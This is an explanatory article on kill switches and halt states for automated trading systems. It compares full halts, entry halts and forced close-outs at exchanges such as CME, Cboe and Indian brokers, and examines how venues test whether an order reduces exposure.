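# Kill switches and halt states for automated systems: whether stopping new activity should also stop the reduction of exposure

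## What a kill switch stops and what it leaves behind

A kill switch is a control that disables an automated system's ability to act. Operators reserve it for times when a system malfunctions or does something nobody intended and there is no time to find out why. Factories fit kill switches to machines. Exchanges and brokers offer them to trading firms, and software developers build them into AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks, such as making payments, with little supervision.

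A kill switch stops a system from taking further action but does not undo what the system has already done. A robot arm that loses power may still be holding a heavy part over somebody's hand. A booking program that stops halfway may have taken a customer's money without reserving the seat. A trading program that stops trading still owns everything it bought. Somebody will then want to lower the part, refund the money or sell the holding, but a halt that blocks every action blocks these too. Engineers, exchanges and regulators have given different answers on whether it should.

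FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures industry trade body, describes a kill switch as a last resort that immediately disables a participant's trading, typically by refusing new orders and cancelling those still waiting. The guidance adds that a switch "may allow for risk-reducing orders while preventing risk-increasing orders." Most of the disagreement is about whether allowing risk-reducing orders should be optional. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018) also includes in its definition that a person must intervene before trading restarts. It expects firms to set out in advance what happens to outstanding orders when the switch is used.

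### Exposure, positions and orders

Exposure is the loss or other harm that can still result from commitments already made, even if nothing new starts. In a market, it comes mainly from positions, which are the amounts of an asset or contract that traders hold (long positions) or owe (short positions). For example, in a futures contract, two parties agree to trade something later at a price fixed now. The buyer is long and gains if the price rises, while the seller is short and gains if it falls.

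The buyer or seller of a futures contract can get out early by making the opposite trade. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) calls this "offset" in its glossary: a trader who has bought contracts sells an equal number for the same delivery month, and a trader who has sold them buys them back. Whether an order increases or reduces exposure therefore depends on what the trader already holds, and nobody can tell from the order alone. An order to sell 100 contracts brings a trader who is long 100 down to zero, but gives a trader who holds nothing a short position of 100. A trader who is long 100 and sells 250 ends up short 150, a larger position than before and in the opposite direction.

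A working order is an instruction to buy or sell that a trader has sent to a venue and that the venue has not yet filled or cancelled. It is potential exposure, which is why FIA advises firms to count working orders together with the current position when they check a limit. But some working orders protect a position. A trader who is long may leave an order to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and cancelling that order removes the protection. FIA says the service that cancels a firm's orders when its connection drops should be optional, because cancelling may lower or raise risk.

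### Three designs

A *full halt* blocks every action, including those that would reduce exposure. An *entry halt* blocks actions that add exposure and permits actions that reduce it. Unlike either halt, a *forced close-out* itself closes open positions or reverses open commitments.

| Design | New actions | Pending actions | Existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Blocks all | Usually cancels all | Leaves them in place, with no way to reduce them through the halted system |
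| Entry halt | Blocks those that add exposure, permits those that reduce it | Cancels those that would add exposure, may keep the rest | Leaves them in place until somebody chooses to reduce them |
| Forced close-out | Blocks all but its own closing actions | Usually cancels all | Closes or reverses them at once, at whatever cost |

Real switches do not always fit one row. The *Kill Switch* at CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, cancels most waiting orders and refuses new ones, while Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* makes the cancelling optional. A single venue may also offer more than one design. In slides for a CFTC committee, CME Group (2012) listed the actions that a clearing firm (the firm that guarantees a trader's obligations to the exchange's clearing house) could choose when a trader hit a risk limit. These included "Blocking of non-risk reducing orders" and a kill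 button.

### One hundred contracts

Suppose a trading program is long 100 futures contracts on a share index that stands at 5,000. Each contract gains or loses $50 for every point the index moves, so the whole position gains or loses $5,000 per point. The program also has a working order to buy 50 more contracts at 4,990. It starts behaving oddly, a supervisor pulls the switch, and the index then falls 20 points, to 4,980.

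Under a full halt, the venue cancels the order to buy 50 more contracts. This avoids a $25,000 loss, because the order would have traded on the way down and those 50 contracts would have lost another 10 points. But the original 100 contracts remain open, and nobody can sell them through the halted account. They lose 20 points at $5,000 a point, or $100,000, and keep gaining or losing $5,000 with every further point until somebody lifts the halt or finds another way to sell.

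An entry halt cancels the same order but still allows sales, which helps only if someone makes them. If a trader notices the position and sells all 100 contracts after the price falls 4 points, the firm loses $20,000 and has no exposure left. If she finds buyers for only 60 at that price, the other 40 lose a further 16 points, or $32,000, for a total loss of $52,000. If she is at lunch and nobody else sells, the firm loses the full $100,000.

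A forced close-out sells the 100 contracts immediately to whoever is buying, without waiting for her. If the average price is 3 points below the last one, the firm loses $15,000 and avoids any further loss from the fall. That is the best result of the three, but it depends on the price assumed. In a thin market, the same sale might average 25 points below the last price and lose $125,000, which is worse than doing nothing. Claxton's *Emergency Controls*, the manual for a small trading bot with a button of this kind, tells users to press it only when getting out matters more than getting a good price.

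The index could also have risen 20 points, in which case the full halt would have left the firm $100,000 richer and the forced close-out would still have cost it $15,000. So the case for allowing a sale cannot depend on prices falling after a halt. The full halt takes away the firm's ability to decide whether to reduce a $25 million bet on the index that it may no longer want.

### When the record is wrong

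All of this assumed that the program's record of its own position was right. Suppose instead that the program malfunctioned by failing to record the sale of 200 contracts. Its record still shows the firm 100 contracts long, but the firm is actually 100 short and would now lose money if the index rose.

An entry halt that relies on the program's record will now permit exactly the wrong trade. A sale of 100 contracts appears to bring the position to zero, so the sale goes through, and the firm is 200 short. If the index then rises 20 points, the firm loses $200,000 instead of the $100,000 it would have lost by leaving things alone. The same check would refuse the one trade that helps. Buying 100 contracts would really close the position, but on the faulty record it appears to raise a long position from 100 to 200. A forced close-out working from that record makes the bad sale by itself, before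 anyone has had a chance to look. The full halt does best here, because it needs no record of the position at all. (If the index fell, the doubled short position would make money. That would be luck.)

To guard against this, FIA recommends that firms frequently compare their own records with the "drop copy", a report of their trades that the exchange sends out in close to real time. This comparison would have shown the missing 200 sales. But FIA also concedes that firms trading through several channels find it hard to get an accurate starting position in time. CME Group (2013) pointed out in a letter to the CFTC that a firm's US position gives an incomplete picture of its risk if the firm holds related positions abroad. People also have the least reason to trust the program's records when they pull the switch, because they pull it when they suspect the program is faulty.

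### Where "off" is safe

A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay without further action and with an acceptably low risk of harm. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", so the risk must stay below an accepted threshold but need not be zero. The paper also repeats the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that the safe state is a property of the thing under control, not of the computer that controls it. People easily forget this when they pull a switch.

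With a paper shredder the two coincide. Cut the power and the blades stop. The half-eaten page can stay there for a week.

Switching off the controls of an aircraft in flight leaves several tonnes of metal moving at speed. Research on emergency landings commonly counts an aircraft's state as safe if some controller could still steer it from there to touchdown within its limits, as *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) explains. By that definition, safety in the air depends on still being able to act. An aircraft can also be within its limits now but already unable to avoid breaking them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart. One of them is just outside that distance but flying too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

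A leveraged position is more like the aircraft. Leverage means that a trader puts down only part of the value at stake. The 100 contracts in the example cover $25 million of shares, and the firm might hold them with a deposit of $1.25 million. If the index falls 5 percent, or 250 points, the firm loses the whole deposit, and it owes any loss beyond that. This can happen even when no program is running. The safe state for such a position is zero contracts, and the firm has to trade to reach it. The PRA expects risk managers to plan for malfunctions that stop trading as well as those that let it run uncontrolled, and the dangers it names include exposure rising beyond the firm's limits.

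According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a car's driving system needs to be "fail-operational", meaning that it keeps working despite a failure, when switching it off would not immediately bring the car to a safe state. The backup needs only limited functions, and only for long enough to reach a safe state. An entry halt similarly disables all of a trading firm's functions except those that reduce its exposure to zero.

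Another way to get that result is to let the faulty part shut down and have something else take over. Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with two motors. When one develops a fault, it stops applying any force. That is a safe condition for the motor, but the car is safe only if the second motor can still steer it. When a trading program stops sending orders, the firm's safety similarly depends on whether a trader or a clearing firm still has access to the contracts.

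### The question and two answers

In 2013 the CFTC asked the futures industry how to design kill switches that would not block orders "that are actually risk reducing" or that offset positions a malfunctioning system had taken on. Two years later, in a proposed rule on automated trading, the CFTC summarised the arguments on both sides from the replies.

CME Group argued that a kill switch should exist solely to remove a firm from the market completely, and that an exception for risk-reducing orders would introduce too much uncertainty and complexity. Every exception requires a test of what counts as reducing exposure, and as the faulty record shows, that test can fail in the same emergency that made the switch necessary. A switch with no exceptions is also easier to predict.

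Two trading firms, Gelber and KCG, suggested that kill switches should leave a firm able to reduce its risk by entering orders by hand. Their reason is that an open position can keep losing money after the program stops, at $5,000 a point in the example above. A halt that blocks all orders stops the people who could repair the damage as well as the software that caused it. KCG also proposed that once a portfolio's risk passed a set threshold, the firm's systems would send only risk-reducing orders, and supervisors could still stop trading altogether. Outside finance, the harm can be physical, and stopping has itself caused accidents.

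The CFTC declined to require an exception because it thought one might bring too much uncertainty or complexity into the market, or might not be technically feasible at the time. It left the design to each firm. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

CME Group, Gelber and KCG all wanted firms to be able to reduce their positions after a kill switch is triggered. Gelber and KCG wanted the switch itself to allow risk-reducing orders, while CME Group said firms could enter them through other tools during a full halt. If those tools work and the right people can reach them within minutes, the firm in the example loses a few points under a full halt. If they fail along with everything else, the firm still holds 100 contracts and remains exposed to moves in the index.

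## How trading venues cancel and block orders

CME Group's *What's New*, a change log for its risk tools, dates the *Kill Switch* to October 2013. Whether a firm can still close a position after someone activates the switch depends mostly on how much of the firm the switch covers and who can turn it off.

### Three levels at CME

CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes three levels at which an administrator can activate the kill switch. The lowest is a session ID, which identifies a program or trading desk when it connects to the exchange. The next is a trading firm, which includes all its session IDs. The highest is a clearing firm, where a kill stops every trading firm whose trades the clearing firm guarantees, including firms that have done nothing wrong.

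Risk administrators at clearing firms get access automatically and can grant it to the trading firms they guarantee. CME staff can act at any level.

Each kill stays in place until someone removes it at the level where it was applied. Suppose a trader kills her program's session, and a minute later the clearing firm applies a kill to her whole firm. If the clearing firm lifts its kill first, her session stays blocked until someone at her own firm restores it. If she restores the session first, the clearing firm's kill still applies, and she can see that kill in the tool but cannot change it. FIA recommends that traders be unable to override a broker's kill, so that they cannot bypass the broker's decision. As a result, people at two companies may have to act before she can sell anything through that session.

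A kill switch that covers only the faulty program's session avoids most of this trouble, because she can still sell the 100 contracts right away through another of the firm's sessions. FIA encourages trading firms to build their own switches that can stop a single trading system.

### Orders that survive the switch

CME blocks new orders in less than a second. It then cancels working orders one after another, which can take longer, so a working order may trade after the block takes effect. In the earlier example, the firm could still end up with the 50 extra contracts.

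CME Group's kill switch cancels day orders, which last for one trading day, and good-till orders, which can carry over to later days. It does not cancel mass quotes, which are batches of buying and selling prices from market makers, the firms that continually offer to trade on both sides. Those quotes can still trade while the firm is unable to send new orders. The switch also does not cancel resting orders while a market is closed or during the last 30 seconds before it opens. If a supervisor activates it 20 seconds before the open, orders already in the queue can still trade when the market opens.

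The blocked firm can do little about any orders that remain. According to CME's short description of the switch, the firm can send only the messages that keep its connection alive, but the fuller list in CME Group's *Message Impact* includes two exceptions. The firm can still withdraw all its quotes at once and cancel all its orders on one matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. CME allows these commands because they may cover exchanges where the firm is not blocked. It rejects requests to cancel a single order or check an order's status.

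CME Group advises the trader to phone its command centre to find out whether an order is still live. She can also check in FirmSoft, a separate tool for viewing and cancelling orders that is listed in CME Group's *Risk Management Services*. Each rejection message shows who imposed the block, so she knows whom to call. CME offers all these controls on a best-efforts basis.

### Losing the stop order

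CME also cancels orders that protect a position. Suppose the firm in the example had left a stop order, an instruction to sell its 100 contracts if the index fell to 4,990. If the index then fell to 4,980, the stop order would have sold the contracts at about 4,990 and limited the loss to roughly $50,000. If the firm had used the kill switch first, CME would have cancelled the stop order and the firm would have lost $100,000. FIA wants exchanges to warn authorised users of the consequences before they activate a kill switch, and the loss of protective orders is easy to miss in an emergency.

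But a stop order protects a firm only if the firm actually holds the position. In the earlier case of the faulty record, the same stop order would have doubled the firm's short position. To spare protective orders, an exchange would first have to identify them, and the test for doing so has problems of its own.

FIA's guidance permits a switch that lets risk-reducing orders through, but does not recommend it over a complete block. CME's *Kill Switch* and the equivalent at Cboe Futures Exchange (CFE) reject all orders, including risk-reducing ones.

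### A block that expires

At CFE, a firm or its clearing firm chooses a firm ID and decides whether to block futures, options or both. CFE then rejects every new order under that ID, on all connections. Cancelling open orders is optional (Cboe, 2025), so a supervisor can stop a program from sending new orders and still keep her stop order. But she must cancel all the open orders or none, so keeping the stop order also keeps the order to buy 50 more contracts. She could phone CFE's trade support to cancel that one.

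A kill at CME lasts until someone lifts it. CFE's block ends automatically when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment, unless someone resets it earlier. CFE told FIA (2025) that a firm has to trigger the switch again at the start of the next business day to keep the block in place. In a holiday timetable from Cboe's *Cancellation of Carried Orders or Quotes Between Sessions*, one segment closes at 10:30 a.m. Chicago time and the restart comes between 4:05 and 4:30 p.m., so a supervisor who triggered the switch just before that close would have only until that afternoon to fix or disconnect the program.

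The automatic reset helps a firm that still holds a position, since nobody has to remember to let the firm back in. But it also lets a faulty program resume trading without anyone checking it. CME's version better fits the PRA's definition of a kill switch, which requires a person to intervene before trading restarts.

Cboe gives conflicting accounts of who may reset the switch before then. Under one passage of its specification, only CFE's trade desk may do so. Under another, a trading firm may reset a switch it pulled itself, and the trade desk resets switches that a clearing firm pulled. The second account is probably the current rule, because Cboe's revision history records a change to it in June 2021.

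A firm that has blocked its own orders may be able to lift the block by including a reset field in its next order. This is convenient for a trader who wants to sell quickly, but a program that adds the field to its orders automatically could unblock itself. A clearing firm's kill prevents this because someone must phone the trade desk before anyone at the blocked firm can trade again.

### What a blocked firm can still do

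Suppose the clearing firm has used CME's kill switch on the whole trading firm, and the 100 contracts are still open. FirmSoft can cancel any remaining orders, but canceling them does not sell the contracts.

The simplest way out is to persuade the clearing firm to lift the kill. That would also let the program send orders again, so somebody should shut down or disconnect the program first and then sell by hand once the kill is lifted.

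A trader might also be able to close the position through a private sale. The *Kill Switch* affects only orders bound for CME's core matching engines, and firms submit privately agreed trades through ClearPort, a separate venue. The trader would have to find a buyer herself, CME would have to permit such trades in the contract, and her clearing firm would have to cooperate. CME told FIA (2025) that clearing firms must set a margin limit on any account that submits block trades (large, privately negotiated trades) through ClearPort, and that they may add position limits.

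She could also sell a related contract on an exchange that the kill does not cover. A clearing firm can block trading only on the exchanges where it guarantees the trader. If her firm clears its CME trades through one clearing firm and its Chicago Board of Trade trades through another, a kill by the first leaves her able to trade on the Chicago Board of Trade. Selling a similar index contract there would offset much of the risk, but her firm would then have two positions to close, and their prices might not move together.

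Moving the contracts to an unblocked account is harder. The CFE rules that Cboe Futures Exchange (2026) filed with the CFTC allow a transfer from one clearing firm to another when the owner stays the same. They otherwise allow transfers to correct errors, after a death or bankruptcy, or in a clearing house's default auction. A permitted transfer moves the exposure without reducing it, so the owner still has to sell from the new account.

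CME sometimes cuts off a firm's connection when a program threatens the exchange's systems, for example by repeatedly sending invalid orders. It may do this before contacting the firm, and it does so whether or not the firm has orders working. Only the clearing firm or a risk administrator can ask CME to restore the connection, and CME wants a written explanation of the failure and the steps that will prevent another. Reopening usually takes 5 to 15 minutes. Unless the trader has another connection, she can only watch the market during that time, while her position gains or loses $5,000 for each point it moves.

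### When the connection drops

A firm whose own network has failed cannot send anything, including requests to cancel its orders. Exchanges therefore offer *cancel-on-disconnect*, which cancels a firm's open orders when its connection goes silent but leaves its positions unchanged.

The procedure in CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* relies on heartbeats, short messages that show a connection is working. If CME receives nothing from the firm for longer than the agreed interval, it sends a test message. If it receives nothing for another interval, it closes the connection and cancels the day orders from that session. Good-till orders stay in place, and an orderly logout doesn't trigger any cancellations. The procedure cannot cancel orders during the no-cancel period before a market opens. When the firm reconnects, it has to enter the cancelled orders again.

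Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* allows two silent intervals before cancelling a firm's orders, and recommends five-second intervals on a fast, reliable line. With that setting, Cboe would cancel the firm's orders after about ten seconds. Under *Cancel on Disconnect* from TMX, Toronto's exchange operator, the affected connection also stops accepting new orders.

CFE has an option for firms that can still send orders but have stopped receiving their drop copy. If every drop-copy feed linked to a connection stops, CFE rejects new orders on that connection until one resumes. It also cancels the working orders there if the firm has chosen that setting. This addresses the earlier problem of the unrecorded sale, since a program that receives no record of its trades soon loses track of what it holds. But CFE also rejects an order that would close the position, even if a trader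 has worked out how much the firm holds by other means.

Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a countdown called *Cancel All Orders After X*. The trader's program asks Kraken to cancel all its orders after a set time and must keep renewing the request to prevent this. Kraken recommends renewing a 60-second countdown every 15 to 30 seconds, so that a brief interruption doesn't trigger the cancellation. It also tells traders to disable the timer before Kraken's planned maintenance, because otherwise it will cancel all their orders when its system comes back.

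The countdown can catch a program that freezes while still connected, provided the frozen part is the one that sends the renewals. It does not catch a program that is making bad trades, because that program keeps renewing it. Once the countdown runs out, Kraken leaves it off until the program requests a new one.

FIA's advice to make cancel-on-disconnect optional suits firms with opposite needs. A market maker displaying hundreds of prices will usually want them cancelled within seconds, because other traders can trade against outdated prices as soon as the market moves. A firm whose only working order is the stop on its 100 contracts will want to keep it. If the firm's connection drops for ten seconds and the exchange cancels the stop, an otherwise harmless fault leaves the position unprotected.

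CME turns the service on for new session IDs and lets clearing firms turn it off. CFE allows less choice. It always enables the service on connections used for quoting, although firms can limit it to day orders. It also cancels orders after a prolonged loss of contact between a firm's connection and one of CFE's matching engines, even if the firm has not asked for that protection.

FIA offers a good argument for CFE's stricter approach: in a major network failure at the firm, the other tools for cancelling orders may fail too, leaving cancel-on-disconnect as the only mechanical way to remove them. A firm that opts out to save its stop order may therefore leave its other orders in the market with nobody able to cancel them. It would do better to send the stop order through a separate session, if the exchange lets it turn off cancel-on-disconnect for that session alone. This arrangement is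 possible where exchanges follow FIA's advice to cancel only the orders from the session that disconnected.

### Switches that require an empty account

Some Indian retail brokers offer a kill switch that works only after the customer has closed every position. Upstox applies this rule separately to each market segment, such as shares or commodity futures (*Launch of Kill Switch API*, 2026). If the customer has no open positions in a segment, the switch cancels any waiting orders there and locks the segment for at least 12 hours. Dhan's *Trader's Control* also requires customers to clear their waiting orders first, but it lets them deactivate the switch through the same interface.

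These brokers mainly want to protect customers from themselves. Upstox says its switch helps prevent impulsive or emotional trading. Zerodha, which has the same rule, describes the lock in *Introducing Kill Switch* as a way of forcing customers to take a break. Dhan's *Now Live* calls the original version of its switch "Kill Switch for Over-Trading", and customers could nominate a "Trade-Buddy" to receive the unlocking code.

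The rule makes sense for that purpose. Without it, someone who locks himself out at noon after losing money all morning could be left with a falling contract that he cannot sell until midnight. If he has to sell everything first, he holds nothing that can lose value during the 12 hours, and he knows exactly how much he has lost before they begin.

The rule fails when a faulty program keeps buying. The customer sells everything, the program buys again, and the broker refuses to activate the switch because a position is open. The customer can stop the purchases by shutting down the computer that runs the program, but then he has much less need for the switch. If the program runs on a server he cannot reach, he can neither shut it down nor get the switch activated.

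It also fails when nobody will buy. If a share has fallen to its daily price limit and there are only sellers, the customer cannot close his position and so cannot block further purchases. When a customer asks Upstox to disable several segments in one request and one of them fails, Upstox leaves all of them enabled. A single unsellable holding could therefore let a faulty program keep trading in every segment on the list, unless the customer sends a separate request for each one.

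Dhan has since added a command that closes every position and cancels every order. A program that is still running could place another order before the customer activates the kill switch, but Dhan also offers an automatic exit that can activate the switch. The customer sets a profit or loss at which Dhan will close the positions, and chooses whether the kill switch follows. Dhan monitors the total profit or loss on its own servers, so the exit does not depend on the customer's program. The switch then becomes part of a forced close-out, which risks a bad price.

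Kotak Neo, another Indian broker, lets customers keep their positions when they activate its switch. They cannot place an ordinary sell order, but they can still close positions at the market price with a tool for selling several at once. For somebody trading by hand, the switch is therefore close to an entry halt. But it blocks only orders from Kotak's own app and website, and an order from a second device that is already logged in still goes through. Orders that programs send through Kotak's trading interface also go through, so a faulty program could keep buying after the customer activates the switch.

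## Deciding whether an action reduces exposure

An entry halt needs a test to distinguish orders that reduce exposure from orders that add to it. The test is easy for a firm with one position and one order. If the firm is long, a sale no larger than the position reduces its exposure. The test is harder when the firm has several pending orders or holds positions that offset each other.

### Two exits from one position

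Suppose the trader from the earlier example is long 100 index futures at 5,000. She leaves a stop order to sell all 100 if the index falls to 4,990, and another order to sell all 100 if it rises to 5,020. Either order alone would close the position. But if the index rises to 5,020 and then falls to 4,990, both orders fill, and she is short 100.

A venue can prevent this by counting the sales that are already waiting. If the trader is long q contracts and her working sell orders add up to W, the venue accepts a new order to sell s contracts only if

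s + W ≤ q

The stop order passes because nothing else is waiting when she sends it. The order at 5,020 fails because 100 + 100 is more than 100. For a short position, the venue applies the same formula to buy orders. A waiting buy order does not make room for more sales, since it may never fill. An order she has asked to cancel still counts until the venue confirms the cancellation.

The venue also has to update q and W at the same instant. Suppose she is long 100 with 60 contracts waiting to be sold, and the 60 fill. If the venue subtracts the 60 from W before q, the record briefly shows 100 contracts held and no sales waiting. An order to sell 100 that arrives then will pass, and it could leave her short 60. If the venue updates q first, the record briefly shows 40 held and 60 waiting, and the venue refuses a sale it should have accepted. That mistake is less harmful because she can send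 the order again. At CFE, Cboe avoids both mistakes by checking limits inside each matching engine in a single step that no other trade can interrupt.

### Orders that wait while the position changes

Under the formula, the trader must either choose between protecting herself against a fall and selling at a profit, or put 50 contracts on each. A reduce-only order, which a venue accepts only if it shrinks an existing position, can avoid this restriction if the venue checks the order again just before it trades. Both of her orders could then stay open, and the venue would cancel one once the other had closed the position. Crypto derivatives exchanges commonly offer orders of this kind.

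Reduce-only orders are difficult to handle when the position changes before they execute. Suppose a trader holds 100 contracts with a reduce-only stop order for all of them, then sells 60 by hand. If the venue cancels the stop because it is now too large, her remaining 40 contracts lose their protection. If the venue trims the stop to 40, those contracts stay protected, but the stop will be too small if she later buys the 60 back. The venue could instead leave the order at 100 and trim it only when it executes. The stop would then fit whatever she holds at the time, but the matching engine would need her exact position in the middle of a trade.

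If a trader places a stop order to exit a long position and then goes short through other trades, the stop order would increase her short position. The venue must then cancel the order or refuse to fill it, no matter when it accepted the order.

### Every combination of fills

A more general rule covers several instruments at once. The venue chooses a measure of risk, R, and accepts a new order only if no combination of fills from that order and the trader's waiting orders would raise R above its current level. If the trader now holds x, then R(x + f) ≤ R(x) must hold for every possible combination of fills f.

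Taken literally, this rule allows both exit orders. If risk is measured by the size of the position regardless of direction, being short 100 is no riskier than being long 100, so selling 200 contracts is acceptable. To prevent this, the venue has to apply the rule to each contract as it trades, so that no fill raises the risk, whatever has filled before it. The first 100 sales reduce the position to zero. Another would increase its size to one, so the venue refuses further sales, and the result is again s + W ≤ q. The trader therefore can't end up short 50, even though that position is smaller than the long position of 100 she started with. The restriction is reasonable because the short position would be a new bet, which she does not need to get out of the old one.

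Cancellations always pass this worst-case test, because removing an order leaves fewer possible fills. Venues tend to give them special treatment. According to *Order Entry Risk Management*, Bitnomial, a US crypto derivatives exchange, rejects messages from a connection that sends more than 50,000 in a second, but never rejects a cancellation for that reason. *Advanced Risk Protection*, a service of the European derivatives exchange Eurex, can impose a minimum delay between a firm's messages once the firm's risk passes a limit, but the delay does not apply to deletions. However, the worst-case test does not count the loss a stop order might prevent, so it allows a trader to cancel a stop order that is her only protection.

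Applying the general rule can take a lot of computing. With 20 orders waiting, there are more than a million combinations of filled and unfilled orders, before counting partial fills. For a single contract, the venue needs only the total of the waiting sales, which is one reason to test each contract separately.

### Net, gross and margin

Whether an action reduces exposure also depends on how exposure is measured. A *net position* is the total of long positions minus the total of short positions. A *gross position* is the sum of the two totals. *Margin* is the deposit a trader must keep against possible losses, so it is smaller when two positions are likely to offset each other.

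These measures can disagree about the same order. Suppose a trader is long 100 ten-year US Treasury note futures for June and short 100 for September. The two prices usually move together. In a 2024 example from CME Group's *Globex Credit Controls*, one such pair needs $425 of margin, while a single contract needs $2,125. If the trader sells the June contracts and keeps the September ones, the figures change as follows:

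| Measure | With both positions | After selling the June contracts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net position | 0 | Short 100 | Exposure rises |
| Gross position | 200 | 100 | Exposure falls |
| Margin | $42,500 | $212,500 | Exposure rises |

Margin is the most sensible measure here, because the September contracts had been protecting the trader from changes in the June price and are now unhedged. Net position leads to the same conclusion but overstates the original hedge, since a net position of zero implies no risk even though June and September prices can change by different amounts.

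Net position is a less reliable measure of exposure when the assets are unrelated. A trader who is long $10 million of a bank's shares and short $10 million of wheat has a net position of zero, yet could lose money on both in one day. Buying back the wheat would normally make her safer, but a test based on net position would block the purchase because it raises her net position to $10 million. A test based on gross position would allow it because her gross position falls from $20 million to $10 million.

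In India, exchanges calculate the total position of a broker that trades shares by netting each client's positions and then adding the sizes of those net positions across clients. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), sets out this method in *Comprehensive Risk Management for Cash Market and Debt Segment*. If one client is long 100 and another is short 100, the broker's total is 200. This makes sense because the broker cannot use one client's profit to pay another client's loss.

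Using margin is difficult because someone has to calculate it for each order. CME Group's credit checks used to take a shortcut, dividing a firm's remaining credit by the average margin on the contracts it had been trading to get a maximum order size. In CME's example, a firm with $860,750 left and an average margin of $6,963 may order at most 124 contracts of any kind. The shortcut therefore rejects an order for 500 five-year Treasury futures, which need only $1,400 each, and an order for 2,000 of the June and September pairs, which need $425 each, although the firm has enough credit for either order.

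The shortcut's more dangerous error is to allow orders that are too large. If the same firm had traded only the five-year futures, the shortcut would have let it order 614 contracts of any kind. An order for 614 share-index futures, at $11,800 of margin each, would require more than $7 million. CME's replacement uses the margin for the contracts in the order.

Even then, CME's check tests whether an order fits within a firm's allowance, not whether it reduces the firm's exposure. The example shows separate allowances for long and short exposure, so a firm that has run out of room to buy may still be able to sell. Eurex likewise compares risk figures from Prisma, its margin system, with preset limits. Depending on the level a firm reaches, Eurex sends an alert, slows the firm's orders or halts its trading. The slowdown applies to orders that close positions as well as those that open them.

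The amount a firm trades is a poor measure of its exposure. Cboe lets a firm cap the total number of options contracts it trades, counting both purchases and sales. If the cap is 150, a firm that buys 100 contracts and sells 50 of them reaches the cap while still holding 50. Cboe then cancels the firm's orders in that product and rejects new ones, so the firm has to reset the count before it can sell the rest.

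### Closing half of a hedge

Consider a fund that is long $10 million of asset A and short $10 million of asset B. Each has a daily volatility of 2 percent, so on a typical day either position gains or loses something like $200,000. (More exactly, $200,000 is the standard deviation of the daily change.) The correlation between the two prices is 0.9, which means that they usually move together and the gains on one position cover most of the losses on the other. The standard deviation of the whole is

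√(200,000² + 200,000² − 2 × 0.9 × 200,000 × 200,000) ≈ $89,000

If the fund now buys back all of asset B, its standard deviation, the risk measure that matters to the fund, more than doubles to $200,000. A test applied to each asset separately will still permit the purchase, because the position in B falls to zero.

The same test can block an order that would reduce risk. Suppose the fund holds only asset A when the halt begins and wants to sell B short as a hedge. This would cut the fund's standard deviation from $200,000 to $89,000, but the test blocks the order because it opens a new position. The fund can still sell A, but if A is hard to sell that day and B is easy, the halt has blocked the quickest way to make the fund safer.

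A test of the whole portfolio would have to consider the size of the order as well as its direction. With a correlation of 0.9, the best hedge for $10 million of A is $9 million of B, so buying back $1 million of B lowers the standard deviation slightly, to about $87,000, and buying back any more raises it. The fund could still get out in alternating steps. After buying back $1 million of B, it could sell up to $1.9 million of A, which brings the standard deviation down to about $78,000, then buy back more of B, and so on. An order that closes both sides together would be much simpler, if the venue accepts one.

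These results depend on the correlation being 0.9. If it fell to zero, the two positions together would have a standard deviation of about $283,000, and closing either one would reduce the risk. Closing one side completely makes the fund riskier if the correlation is above 0.5 and safer if it is below. Somebody has to estimate the correlation from past prices and then rely on that estimate in an emergency, when prices may be behaving unusually. Testing each asset separately gives the wrong answer for a well-hedged fund, but it needs no estimate, and the test's designer can say in advance which orders it will allow.

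### Hedges in a banned stock

Indian exchanges have had to choose between these tests. When traders' combined positions in a stock's futures and options pass 95 percent of a market-wide limit, the stock enters a *ban period*, when traders may only reduce their exposure to it. Exchanges used to measure that exposure by counting contracts. SEBI's *Measures for Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring in Equity Derivatives* (2025) replaced the count with a total that weights each option by its *delta*, the number of futures contracts that would gain or lose the same amount after a small change in the stock's price.

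Suppose a trader holds one futures contract and two put options, which gain value when the stock falls. Each put has a delta of −0.5, so together they offset the futures contract's delta of one, and her total delta is zero. If she sells the puts, she holds one contract instead of three, but her delta rises from zero to one. The sale therefore reduces her position if it is measured by the number of contracts but increases it if it is measured by delta.

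The Indian broker FYERS blocks such an order. According to its help page on the new rules, customers who want to close both sides of a hedge in a way that reduces risk should contact the broker. So a customer trying to leave the market altogether may need a person's help.

Whether an action counts as reducing exposure also depends on when exposure is measured. Business Today (2025) reported that SEBI's rule measures it at the end of the day, and that a trader with a delta of +10 or −10 may bring it to zero by the end of the next. Under such a rule, a trader who holds puts and a futures contract could sell the puts in the morning and the contract in the afternoon. But Upstox's *New Exposure Rules for F&O Ban Period* told customers to expect several checks a day from 8 December 2025, and one of these could fall between the two sales. A trader who increases her position during a ban also faces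 a penalty. NSE Clearing's *Measures for Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring in Equity Derivatives* (2025) ended an interim procedure for that penalty on 6 December.

Delta also changes without anyone trading. In CME Group's 2024 example, the delta of a put on share-index futures falls from 0.479 on a Friday to 0.345 the following Tuesday (ignoring the minus sign) because the index has risen. A trader who was long 100 futures and held 209 of these puts would have been almost perfectly hedged on Friday, so selling 28 futures then would have added to her exposure. By Tuesday the puts would offset only 72 of her futures, and the same sale would bring her exposure back to zero. A venue still using Friday's delta would refuse the sale because it would calculate that her exposure was increasing.

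### Risk reduction mode

The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) uses a test of this sort for brokers that are running out of capital. A broker has to deposit capital to cover the margin on its positions. For commodity derivatives, NSE's *Risk Reduction Mode* (2023) sets out a procedure that works as follows:

1. When margins take up 90 percent of a broker's capital, NSE puts the broker into risk reduction mode and cancels all its unfilled orders.
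2. If a new order reduces an open position, NSE accepts it.
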